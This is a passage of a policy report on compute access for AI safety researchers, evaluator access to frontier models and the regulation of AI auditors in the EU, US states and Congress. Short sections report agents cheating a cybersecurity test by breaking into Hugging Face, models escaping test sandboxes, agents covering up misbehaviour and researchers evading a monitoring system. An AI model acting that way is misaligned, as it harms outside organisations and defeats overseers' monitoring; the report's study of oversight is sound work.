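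| Route | Who may apply | Maximum per project | Equivalent running non-stop | How applications proceed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIRR Gateway | UK researchers, including first-time users | 10,000 GPU hours in 3 months | About 5 chips | No closing date |
| AIRR Rapid Access | Small and medium-sized UK organisations developing AI products | 20,000 GPU hours in 3 months | About 9 chips | No closing date |
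| AIRR AI Open Access | UK academics, companies and public bodies | 1.4 million GPU hours in 6 or 12 months | 320 or 160 chips | Applicants review each other, then a partial lottery |
| EuroHPC Fast Lane | Small companies and start-ups | 50,000 GPU hours in 3 months | About 23 chips | First come, first served, with approval within 4 working days |
| EuroHPC AI for Science | Academics, public bodies, and companies in EU-funded projects | 90,000 node hours in 6 months | About 21 nodes (servers) | Expert review, then order of arrival |

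The Gateway maximum is roughly the computing time that the typical academic in the 2024 survey already had, if that academic's four GPUs ran all the time. But a team with a Gateway allocation can use its hours on many chips at once. For example, it could run the trillion-parameter model on sixteen chips for 26 days.

European academics wait longer than European companies. Under EuroHPC JU's *Call for Proposals for AI for Science and Collaborative EU Projects* (2025), experts judge proposals on excellence, innovation and impact, and the quality of the plan. A team that missed the cut-off on 1 September 2026 had to wait until 30 October, and then up to another month for access. A wait of up to three months is long for a team that wants to test a newly released model.

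### One application to Isambard-AI

Suppose a British university team wants to test whether fine-tuning can remove the safeguards from an open-weight model that biologists use. It needs 100,000 GPU hours, enough to run 200 chips for about three weeks. That is ten times the Gateway limit, so the team applies to the UK government's *AI open access call*, which offers 50,000 to 1.4 million GPU hours per project.

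The team's project first has to fit the call's priorities, which are AI for scientific discovery, engineering biology, fusion energy, materials science, medical research and quantum technology. The list does not include AI safety or evaluation. The team can present its project as engineering biology, but a team studying whether agents deceive their users would find it harder to qualify.

A project lead at lecturer level or above must apply by 17 July 2026. The online form covers the project, the computing time and the team members. Assessors score only a separate document, in which the team has to show four things:

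1. The project matches a priority area and is likely to produce credible results.
2. It is ambitious or new, or offers a significant opportunity that depends on AIRR.
3. The team has used GPUs before and cannot make progress without more of them.
4. The team has considered the ethical issues and has a plan for managing them.

UKRI, the national research funder, checks that each application is eligible. The applicant teams then review the proposals. Each team receives up to five from a different pool, so its scores cannot affect its own ranking. If a team misses the review deadline, UKRI automatically rejects its proposal.

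UKRI sorts the applications into three tiers. Top-tier applications have priority for the computing time, with a partial lottery if there is not enough for all of them. Middle-tier applications may then enter a partial lottery for whatever is left. The lottery makes sense because reviewers can usually spot a weak proposal but have little basis for ranking two good ones. UKRI and the responsible ministry make the final decision.

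The earliest start date is 24 August, 38 days after the deadline. A successful team receives an offer letter and a link to the machine. Quotas spread the team's use of the machine over the project, and the government can pause the team's access if a more urgent national project needs the chips.

The call offers about 8 million GPU hours, enough for 160 projects of the minimum size but fewer than six of the maximum. It provides no money, so the university must find the researchers' salaries elsewhere. A small evaluation company would also have to cover at least 30 per cent of the eligible costs of an industrial research project, because subsidy rules limit the share that free computing time can cover.

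### What it costs to test a closed model

Evaluators cannot use supercomputer time to test closed models, so they have to buy access from the developer. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, released its FrontierMath Erdős set in September 2026. It has 68 problems and a spending cap of $300 per problem, so running the set once on one model costs up to $20,400. Because a model's answers vary between runs, an evaluator might want to run the set five times, which would cost up to $1.02 million for ten models. UK AISI's largest Challenge Fund grant, about $266,000, would cover 13 single runs at the cap.

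Gundlach and colleagues found in November 2025 that the cost of running frontier benchmarks had grown 3- to 18-fold a year. At that rate, the $20,400 test would cost about $61,000 to $367,000 a year later. These increases apply to testing the newest models, which often do much more computing before they answer. Over the same period, it can become cheaper to match an older score with a newer, more efficient model.

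An evaluator can save money by using only some of the problems. A random quarter of the Erdős set, 17 problems, would cost at most $5,100, but the margin of error would roughly double. A sample this small may be enough to detect a large jump in ability but not to compare two similar models.

### Are public clusters too small to matter?

Public clusters are small compared with those of the leading companies. Assuming roughly 10^15 operations per second for each chip, Isambard-AI would need about 212 days, running nothing else, to perform the 10^26 operations that define a frontier developer. Britain's planned twentyfold expansion over five years will not close the gap either. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* reports that the training compute of notable models has been doubling roughly every five months, a rate at which it grows twentyfold in under two years.

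A large company may use more computing power for safety research alone than outside researchers can get. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) cites an estimate by Anthropic that about 6 per cent of its research compute went to safety. The estimate is rough because it is based on labels for a single week. At that share, a hypothetical company with 100,000 accelerators for research would use 6,000 of them for safety, more than Isambard-AI has in total.

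However, checking a model takes far less computing power than building one. Sixteen accelerators can run a model that took thousands to train. Ellen Zegura, a senior NSF official, accepts that the agency will be "priced out" of the highest end. In FedScoop's *NSF’s AI agenda*, she argues that researchers need broad access to the next level down, within "shooting distance" of the top, to test ideas that others may later scale up. This is a reasonable aim for evaluation, but a finding about a small model may not hold for a much larger one.

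### Does safety research get a fair share?

Judging by the schemes' stated priorities, only a small share of public computing time seems to go to safety or evaluation, though their calls and announcements give no figure. The EuroHPC AI Factories focus on small companies and start-ups, and the University of Cambridge describes Zenith as a platform for AI in science. At Isambard-AI, start-ups backed by the government's £500 million Sovereign AI fund can each receive up to 1 million GPU hours, according to the University of Bristol's *Isambard-AI supercomputer powers £500m UK Sovereign AI fund*.

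Medical and fusion research also have a good claim to public computing time, but reserving a small share for safety research would take little from them. Isambard-AI could supply about 47.7 million GPU hours a year if every chip ran constantly. Two per cent of that is about 950,000 hours, which is slightly less than the maximum for one Sovereign AI start-up and would cover nine projects the size of the fine-tuning study. UK AISI already gives safety researchers time on Isambard-AI, as it did with Geodesic, but a published quota would let outsiders plan around it and see how much time is reserved for safety.

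### Can open-weight models stand in for closed ones?

More GPUs do not give outside researchers access to closed models, but outsiders can study open-weight models that are not far behind. In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by about three months on average. A study it published a year earlier had put the lag at about a year, but the two estimates use different measures. The gap may also be wider than average in a particular skill, such as hacking.

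Open-weight models that lag only slightly behind closed ones are useful for developing tests and for learning how a type of failure arises. Some findings, such as jailbreaks, can also apply directly to closed models. But a developer can add filters and monitoring to its closed model that the open-weight model lacks. Evaluators have to test the closed system itself to find out whether those safeguards work.

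## What access do government evaluators have to AI models?

An evaluator can test a closed system as an ordinary customer, but needs the developer's cooperation for deeper access. The list below describes the levels of access from shallowest to deepest, using the hypothetical model Heron, described earlier, as an example.

1. Public interface: the evaluator sends prompts and reads the answers. This can show whether an ordinary user could get Heron to plan a break-in to a company's network, so the evaluator needn't take the developer's word for it.
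2. Safeguards switched off: the developer supplies a version without its filters and trained refusals. When the public version refuses to plan the break-in, the evaluator cannot tell whether Heron is unable or only unwilling. The unprotected version shows what an attacker would gain from a successful jailbreak.
3. Reasoning traces and logs: the evaluator reads the model's written reasoning, along with records of its actions. These may reveal that Heron behaved well because it had recognised the exercise as a test.
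4. Fine-tuning: if Heron does badly at hacking tasks, some extra training can show whether it has an ability that prompts failed to bring out. Its written reasoning may not settle this, because a model need not write down everything that affects its answer.
5. Weights: the evaluator can use interpretability methods to look for signs that Heron distinguishes tests from real use even when its written reasoning never mentions the difference.
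6. Staff on site: the evaluator works in the developer's offices, reads internal documents and talks to employees. No experiment on the model can show whether a manager released Heron despite a warning from the safety team.

Developers do not always grant these levels in order. METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, has often worked from documents and conversations. For its October 2025 review of Anthropic's report on sabotage risk, METR received an unredacted copy, a draft critique by Anthropic staff, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which covers a later Anthropic report, drew on five passages that readers of the public version could not see or assess, and on answers to more than two dozen questions.

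In early 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test internal models and read their reasoning. According to Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*, a repost of METR's own summary, the companies could decide which non-public evidence METR disclosed but had no editorial control. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* adds that, except where the report notes otherwise, nothing the companies held back was important to its conclusions. Such a statement takes little effort to make and is very useful to readers judging how much to worry about the gaps.

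A government institute could use all of this material too. Whether it gets any depends mostly on its legal position.

### Voluntary agreements in Britain and the United States

CAISI and UK AISI both work through voluntary agreements with developers. CAISI's agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic date from 2024, and the Trump administration has since renegotiated them. In May 2026, CAISI added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to the Miami Herald's *US government to test AI models, expand oversight* (2026). CAISI said at the time that it had completed more than 40 evaluations.

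Voluntary access can come sooner than access under a law. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding flaws in software, and limited it to selected partners. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reported in May that UK AISI had tested Mythos directly. The European Commission still had no access after four or five meetings with Anthropic about the model. OpenAI had offered the Commission its GPT-5.5 Cyber model without being asked. A Commission spokesman would not say whether the Commission had asked Anthropic for access, so the episode does not prove that Anthropic refused. But it shows how much access depended on what each company chose to offer.

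This arrangement has an obvious weakness, since a developer can refuse testing or agree only to a narrow test. In *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, Hatheway (2026) also objects that CAISI describes itself as the industry's "primary point of contact" in government and concentrates on national security, which leaves out matters such as privacy. She accepts that its security tests may be rigorous but does not consider them independent of industry influence. The figure of 40 evaluations shows that companies cooperate routinely, but not how much access they gave or whether any company refused a request.

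### What the European AI Office can demand

The AI Office has been able to enforce its legal powers over providers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can request technical documentation, run its own evaluations and order corrective steps (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026). A provider that does not cooperate risks a fine.

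Under Article 91 of the AI Act, the Office can ask a provider for documents and other information it needs to check compliance. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, each request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information wanted, set a deadline, and warn of fines for incorrect or misleading answers.

Under Article 92 of the EU AI Act, the AI Office may evaluate a model if the provider's information is insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks, particularly after an alert from its scientific panel of independent experts. It can appoint outside experts to do the evaluation and request access through an API or other technical means, including source code. The article does not mention model weights, so a developer might contest a demand for them.

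The Office first used its Article 91 power in late August, on 29 August according to Mondaq or 24 August according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq describes two sets of requests. One went to developers of some of the most advanced models and covered safety, security, independent external evaluations and monitoring of models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data and had stayed out of informal talks with the Office.

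It is unclear whether companies had to answer the requests. Mondaq calls such requests legally binding, but Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, reports that the Office titled them "Simple request for information". For AI systems under the Office's supervision, a company need not answer a "simple" request, though it risks a fine if it answers and misleads the Office. Neither account makes clear whether the same rule applied to these requests about models.

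By October the Commission was reviewing the replies. Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reports that the recipients included Chinese companies and that a request does not itself imply wrongdoing. According to the article, more than 30 companies replied about safety and security, whereas Mondaq gives that number for the requests about training data. The Commission has not named the recipients, so outsiders cannot easily resolve the discrepancy.

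The Commission also took a firmer tone. After the incidents involving OpenAI's agents, its spokesman Thomas Regnier said on 11 September that it could evaluate models and require providers to reduce risks (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions in November. It asked how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed in response. It also asked about reports that new frontier models were becoming technically harder to monitor.

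All of this produced documents written by the companies under scrutiny. The Commission appears not to have opened an Article 92 evaluation by late November. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers urged EU leaders to move on to evaluations. They pointed out that the Act's most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and asked the EU to build the capacity to check claims about computing power and test results.

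So far, the AI Office has the strongest legal powers, but there is little public evidence that it has done hands-on testing, while the British institute has tested a model that the Commission could not access. The comparison is a little unfair to the Office, which had held its enforcement powers for less than four months at the time. Its first contested evaluation will be better evidence of how useful those powers are than another round of letters.

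### The White House testing framework

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that gave federal agencies 60 days to set up a voluntary scheme for testing frontier models, mainly for their ability to carry out cyberattacks. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) describes how the order expects it to work:

1. A developer asks the government whether a model under development is powerful enough to qualify.
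2. Federal agencies judge the model's cyber abilities with classified benchmarks.
3. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) consults other officials and decides whether it is a "covered frontier model".
4. If it is, the developer can give federal evaluators access for up to 30 days before sharing it with "other trusted partners".

The developer can choose not to take part in the scheme, and it can release a model without approval or waiting for the testers to finish. The time limit also matters for tests of agents. To finish the 30,000 one-hour trials from the Heron example in 30 days, federal testers would have to run at least 42 at once.

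The administration finalised the framework by the start of August and met companies to discuss it. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* notes that the official who confirmed this gave no details of its contents. Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, reports that the White House would not disclose who had seen it or when companies would start using it. The public therefore knows the outline in the June order, but not the final criteria, the companies invited or the people doing the tests. Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* reports that unnamed sources told Politico the vetting would cover only the top products of American developers and exempt cheaper AI software.

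At least one company, OpenAI, has used the scheme. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said in early September that the company had submitted its Astra model for review and called the process "productive". CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that neither the government nor a company has to publish the results or even reveal that a review took place. The framework was still confidential on 10 September, and there is no sign that the White House has released it since.

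In *The White House's Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation* (2026), Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that this secrecy defeats the purpose of testing. An evaluation is supposed to give the public a second opinion on a developer's safety claims. Londoño says that outsiders cannot check whether the evaluators are competent or their assumptions sound, so they have to take the word of the government and the companies. A company may appear to have passed because it had political friends or failed because it had political enemies. Londoño also asks whether a developer could still be liable for harm if its safety claim proved false after the government had accepted it.

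Semafor's columnist counters that the scheme has a narrower purpose, which is to give the government early knowledge of what is coming. He argues that this knowledge is strategically valuable for cyberattack and defence, and that officials would want to keep it private anyway. He adds that nobody can yet certify a model as "safe", so there is little to reveal. Secrecy also has a technical advantage, because developers cannot train their models on test questions they have never seen.

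These are good reasons to hide the test tasks and the details of any weakness they uncover, but not the definition of a covered model, which would be of little use to an attacker. Londoño accepts secrecy about the tasks and weaknesses but objects to hiding the definition. The columnist concedes that keeping the whole process secret does not inspire confidence. The administration could answer much of the criticism by publishing the criteria and a list of completed reviews while keeping the test questions secret.

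CAISSI's silence and its informal reporting line to the White House, both described earlier, make the framework's secrecy harder to defend. La Nación's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reports that the centre's acting director also heads its parent institute, and that critics worry findings will be muted to suit the technology industry. Because the framework is confidential, outsiders would have little chance of noticing if that happened.

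### Evaluators inside the companies

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged employee-like access for outside evaluators, and Altman promised that OpenAI would match it. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) explains that such evaluators can observe a model during training, question staff and check whether the company keeps its safety commitments. These private organisations may have deeper access than developers give most government institutes.

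The first difficulty was who would control the reports. Amodei had said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". But Reuters' sources, cited in The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, said that as late as 5 October Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over publication. The companies feared that evaluators would carry trade secrets to rivals. Anthropic replied that this account did not accurately describe all its discussions, and that evaluators it already knew controlled their own conclusions. OpenAI said it wanted only to redact confidential information, not to approve whole reports.

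Anthropic's terms for METR's access became public on 15 October. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees now have desks, company hardware and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged material or the model's architecture. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings but can require narrowly defined redactions, and METR can publicly object to those without revealing what they cover.

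Other evaluators get less access. Anthropic is setting up three tiers of access, and METR is in the highest. An evaluator in the lowest tier investigates a narrow question and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is in this tier while it reviews the chemical and biological weapons chapter of an Anthropic risk report. The middle tier offers more information than the lowest and lets evaluators publish without approval.

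Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) argues that outsiders should examine the company's safety evidence and publish reasoned conclusions, because Anthropic cannot publish all of it without helping malicious actors or competitors. Anthropic also compares embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, though Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* notes that the company admits the parallel is imperfect. Banks cannot choose or dismiss their examiners, whereas Anthropic chose METR, and only Anthropic's promise and a contract keep METR there.

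OpenAI announced its agreements on 16 November, with four organisations. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, sets out the terms:

- Apollo Research will place six people at OpenAI for four months to examine whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward. METR had proposed a broader survey.
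- Transluce will spend six weeks checking the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests, and cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.
- Goodfire will study the inner workings of models, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's researchers.

Under Apollo's terms, OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential evidence, but may not do so just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what an OpenAI employee tells it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. For example, if an engineer told Apollo that a monitoring system had been off for a week, and Apollo had neither confirmation nor records, it could report only that it had been unable to publish something relevant.

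Thezvi welcomes the projects and the choice of partners but concludes that the projects fall short of Altman's pledge. The evaluators have no access to OpenAI's internal messaging system and can speak only to some staff, and none of the four is assigned to check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), written before the agreements, warned that embedded evaluations might achieve little if evaluators lacked access or resources, or if their findings had little influence on decisions.

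In October OpenAI fired three safety researchers for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. Two of them believe the real reason was how they communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes, according to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), a repost of a CNBC report. Outsiders cannot tell who is right, but employees who fear for their jobs will be less candid with evaluators, even evaluators who work on site.

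Six companies, including Google, Meta and Nvidia, agreed in an accord signed in September to use outside auditors or evaluators. The White House has since added dates to these promises. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and will aim to have a board committee review their compliance by 31 January 2027. The accord is voluntary, like the testing framework, so a company that misses a date faces little consequence beyond embarrassment.

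### When a test causes harm

Deep access can make testing more dangerous. To measure how well an agent can hack, testers have it attack a target, usually an imitation network isolated from the internet. If the isolation fails, the agent may go on to attack real organisations. That failure is more dangerous when the safeguards are switched off, because the model is then less likely to refuse.

Tests of AI models have caused harm several times in 2026. OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Claude models escaped supposedly sealed test environments and entered the systems of outside organisations. Test runs by UK AISI, a government evaluator, also caused harm in July 2026, as did misconfigured tests run by Irregular, a security contractor.

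Evaluators can also leak what developers entrust to them. Attackers stole a key that gave METR access to public models and later probed its public-facing systems. METR believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive, but a developer could reasonably cite the episode as a reason not to hand over weights.

Since the July incidents, testers have paid more attention to the systems that monitor agents during tests. In October METR argued that developers should protect these systems as critical to security, because agents had begun to cover up evidence of misbehaviour. That month it also reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal monitoring system and found several new ways to evade it. OpenAI's November agreements require the two sides to settle the scope, access and safety arrangements before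 an assessment begins.

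## Who approves and checks private evaluators and auditors?

Anthropic and OpenAI chose the evaluators who now work inside them, and no law required anyone else to vet those evaluators first. In 2026 American lawmakers began to write rules for private evaluators and auditors. California passed two laws on who may audit AI systems, Illinois required audits of the largest developers, and two members of Congress drafted a federal licence for auditors.

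An evaluation tests a model, while an audit checks whether a company has followed a law, a standard or its own published rules. The government institute that found Heron could break into a simulated network was evaluating it. An auditor would ask whether Heron's developer had promised to test for that ability, whether it ran the test before release, and what it did about the result. A developer that promised very little can therefore pass an audit even if its model is dangerous, and the developer of a harmless model can do badly because it kept no records.

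### An audit, step by step

Suppose Heron's developer has published a safety framework in which it promises to run a hacking test on every major version of the model and to have two executives approve each release.

1. Scope: the auditor and the developer agree which models, promises and dates the audit covers. If it covers only released versions, it will miss a version that the company uses internally.
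2. Criteria: the auditor turns each promise into something it can check, such as whether staff finished the hacking test before the release date and recorded the result. A promise of "appropriate testing" gives the auditor little to work with.
3. Evidence: the auditor reads logs, interviews staff and perhaps repeats some tests. If there were 40 versions and the developer skipped the test on four, a random sample of ten has about a 70 per cent chance of including at least one of the four.
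4. Findings: the auditor lists where the developer fell short, judges how serious each failure is and lets the developer respond.
5. Opinion: the auditor signs an overall conclusion. In financial auditing, a clean opinion means the auditor found no serious problem, a qualified one makes stated exceptions, and an adverse one means the accounts are unreliable. An auditor who could not get enough evidence gives no opinion and explains why.
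6. Publication: the report goes to the developer, a regulator, the public or some combination of them.

Financial auditors also distinguish two levels of assurance, which are easy to confuse in a press release. With "reasonable assurance", the auditor has done enough work to state that a claim is correct. With "limited assurance", the auditor has done less work and states only that it found nothing to suggest the claim is wrong.

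### Registration, accreditation and licensing

Registration puts an auditor on an official list. Clients can see who the auditor is and people know where to send complaints, but the auditor may not have had to prove any skill.

Accreditation is a recognised body's judgment that an auditor is competent and impartial. The body usually assesses the auditor against a published standard and renews the accreditation from time to time. Auditors without accreditation can normally stay in business, although clients may avoid them.

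A licence is legal permission to do the work. It guarantees only what the authority checks before granting it, which may be limited to whether the applicant has paid the fee or may cover a great deal more.

The names in the new laws do not always match these definitions. California's auditor "registration" will be compulsory, like a licence, but involves no check of competence. Its separate "designation" for expert auditors is closer to accreditation.

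### California's two laws

Governor Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405 on 9 September 2026. SB 813 creates the status of independent verification organisation (IVO) for auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. The state's Government Operations Agency has until 1 January 2028 to write the application requirements and selection criteria, according to the enacted text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). Companies, universities, non-profits and individuals can apply.

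The agency must consider whether an applicant has enough technical staff, manages conflicts of interest and is free from control by the company it assesses. That company may pay an IVO market rates, but the fee cannot depend on the result. The agency must also write procedures for suspending or ending a designation on grounds such as false statements, conflicts of interest and poor cybersecurity.

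Each IVO must report yearly to the agency and the legislature on its methods and on relevant changes to its governance or funding. The law does not require it to publish its findings about any company. Companies do not have to hire an IVO, and the office of Senator McNerney, the law's author, calls the framework voluntary.

AB 1405 is stricter about who may conduct audits. From 1 January 2029, nobody may sell or conduct a "covered" audit in California without registering. An audit is covered if it examines the controls a company needs for its AI to comply with state law, so the rule applies to audits of many companies besides frontier developers. According to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), an auditor registers by supplying its contact details, any accreditations, a description of its services and a standard operating procedure. The state will publish this information with a statement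 that registration is not an endorsement.

The independence rules are more specific than those in SB 813. An auditor cannot check a system it helped build, so an evaluator that designed part of a developer's monitoring system could not later audit that part. Anyone who held a relevant job at the company within the past 12 months cannot join the audit team.

Movement in the other direction, from auditor to client, is easier. An earlier version of the law barred auditors from taking a job with a client for 12 months after an audit. The final law bars them from seeking or accepting one only while they are working on the audit, so an auditor could apply to the developer days after signing a clean opinion.

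The audit report goes to the company that paid for it. It must list deficiencies, possible remedies and any gaps in the auditor's access, and the auditor must keep the supporting documents for ten years. Members of the public can report misconduct, and the agency can remove an auditor after giving notice and a chance to fix or contest the problem. Accountants can follow their own profession's standards instead of the law's report and independence rules. If an accountant breaks the law, the agency refers the case to the state accountancy board, which already has procedures for investigating accountants.

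### Illinois makes the audit compulsory

Illinois enacted SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, in July 2026. It requires large developers to hire an independent third party to audit their compliance every year. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the third state law of its kind, after California's and New York's, and the first to require such audits. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the audit duty starts a year later (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026).

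The audit tests whether a developer follows the protocols it has published. The law firm Akerman points out that California and New York already required such protocols but had no clear way of checking whether developers followed them. A company that writes its own rules and reports on its own compliance can set lenient rules and overstate how well it follows them. The Illinois audit addresses the second risk, but the company still writes the protocols, which must cover subjects the state specifies.

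Illinois seems to have done less to regulate the auditors themselves. LegiScan's summary of the bill that passed the legislature, *IL SB0315* (2026), lists rules on the auditor's access and on reporting, keeping and publishing the results, but mentions no licence, register or body that approves auditors. If a developer hired an auditor biased in its favour, the state might argue that the audit was not independent and seek a penalty from the developer, but that would take longer than removing the auditor from a register.

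California's auditor registry opens a year after the Illinois audit requirement begins. A developer could use the same audit firm in both states, but the first Illinois audits will take place before California has registered any auditors.

### The White House Accord

The six companies that signed the accord of 29 September 2026 have until the end of 2026 to hire an external auditor, a year sooner than Illinois requires. Because the accord is voluntary, each company can choose its auditor and replace one it dislikes, and no official can enforce rules on who qualifies, which conflicts of interest disqualify an auditor or what must be made public.

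Justine Gluck, a policy analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, told MLex (2026) that 2027 would be "the year of the AI audit". If so, most audits of frontier developers that year will be voluntary, because the Illinois audit requirement will not yet apply.

### The draft federal licence

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft of 2 June by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, contains by far the most detailed scheme. It would require large frontier developers to hire a licensed independent verification organization (IVO) within a year of enactment and twice a year after that. The director of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) would grant the licences.

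An applicant would have to submit a plan explaining its tests and methods, how it would make developers correct problems, and how it would keep up with the technology. Before granting a licence, the director would have to find the whole plan adequate and the applicant independent of the AI industry. The independence requirement is awkward because the industry would be hiring the IVO. The draft leaves the detailed rules on conflicts of interest and funding to the director.

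These auditors would judge whether a developer's safeguards are good enough as well as whether it follows its own framework. Under the draft, a model passes if its anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the size and probability of both. Suppose an auditor expects a model to bring $2 billion of benefits but thinks it could cause a $1 trillion disaster. If the probability of disaster is 1 in 1,000, the expected harm is $1 billion and the model passes, but at 1 in 400 the expected harm is $2.5 billion and it fails. No existing test can distinguish between those two probabilities, so two honest auditors could easily reach opposite conclusions.

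Developers would have to give auditors unredacted records and access to staff and systems. They could impose narrow security restrictions, but the report would have to describe any that limited the audit. An auditor who learned that an earlier favourable finding no longer held would have seven days to tell the director, which is useful when models change between audits.

The reports would go to the director and to any state attorney general who asked for them. They would be exempt from freedom of information requests, even if they contained an adverse opinion. The public would see a redacted version of the developer's framework.

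The director would have to revoke an auditor's licence if the auditor lost its independence, departed seriously from its plan or used obsolete methods. The auditor would also lose its licence if models it had verified turned out to lack acceptable safeguards. Expert panels would advise on these decisions, but the director alone would make them, and the centre's recent leaders have stayed in the job for only days or months.

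The draft's audit rules would also lapse three years after enactment unless Congress renewed them. The first audits would be due after 12 months, leaving time for only four or five rounds. The director would have to spend that first year writing the regulations and licensing the auditors.

| Scheme | Who may audit | Conflict-of-interest rules | Who sees the results | Who can remove an auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
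| California SB 813 | Auditors the state designates as experts, though companies need not use them | Client may pay, but not according to the result | The law requires no publication of audit findings | Government Operations Agency, by ending the designation |
| California AB 1405 | Anyone who registers, from 2029 | No auditing one's own work; 12-month gap for a client's former staff | The client | The same agency, or the accountancy board for accountants |
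| Illinois SB 315 | An independent third party the developer hires, from 2028 | Auditor must be independent | The law includes reporting and publication rules | The bill's summary names no one |
| White House Accord | An external auditor the company hires | None the government can enforce | Up to the company | The company |
| Draft federal act | IVOs with a federal licence | Independence from the AI industry, with details left to regulations | CAISI's director and participating attorneys general | CAISI's director |

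### What the profession proposes for itself

All five schemes use the word "audit", which could mean two weeks of reading documents or a year of close inspection. AVERI, a non-profit founded by former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage, has proposed four AI Assurance Levels to show how thorough an audit is.

At level 1, an auditor examines a system for a limited time and relies heavily on what the company provides. Much of today's outside testing is similar. At higher levels, auditors have deeper access and check more independently, so their conclusions depend less on the company's honesty. Level 4 is continuous verification designed to hold up even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. AVERI has in mind a standard that rival countries could rely on in a treaty.

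In the Heron audit, a level 1 auditor might accept the developer's exported test logs. An auditor at the top level would need to know that nobody had deleted any, perhaps by comparing them with records of what the company's chips were doing. That takes much more access, and few companies would volunteer for it. But stating the audit's level would at least keep people from mistaking a brief review for a thorough one. California's two laws don't set such levels.

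The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations that includes METR and Transluce, has written AEF-1, a voluntary standard that sets minimum conditions for independence, access and transparency in outside assessments. An evaluator that ignores it risks only its reputation. The standard may be most useful in negotiations, because a small evaluator can more easily refuse a contract that lets the developer suppress findings if its competitors have agreed to refuse the same terms.

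### Would private auditors be too lenient?

The case for private auditors is mostly about speed. They can pay salaries that a ministry cannot, and the state can supervise a few audit firms instead of building the expertise to inspect every developer itself. According to Citizen Portal, a site that covers public meetings, the head of the Transparency Coalition told a hearing on an earlier draft of AB 1405 that business would not work without audited financial statements. He argued that registered auditors could bring similar public confidence to AI.

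Financial audits such as Enron's also show how this can go wrong. When the audited company chooses the auditor, audit firms can compete for its business by being lenient. The Gujarat trial took that choice away from the plants, but none of the five schemes takes it away from AI companies. California forbids fees that depend on the result, but an auditor that writes a harsh report can still lose next year's contract.

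The federal draft does the most to prevent lenient audits. It would let a director order extra audits to try to reproduce earlier findings, like the back-checks in Gujarat, and an auditor that had approved a badly protected model could lose its licence. AB 1405 relies more on employees to report misconduct. It bars audit firms from silencing or punishing employees who report violations, and an employee is more likely than an outsider to know that a colleague removed a finding at a client's request. But because reports go only to clients, outsiders will struggle to notice if a firm never finds problems.

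### Does an audit give a company legal cover?

Under an early version of SB 813, a private body approved by the attorney general would have certified AI models. If a certified model then injured someone, the court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the victim proved otherwise (CalMatters, *SB 813*, 2026).

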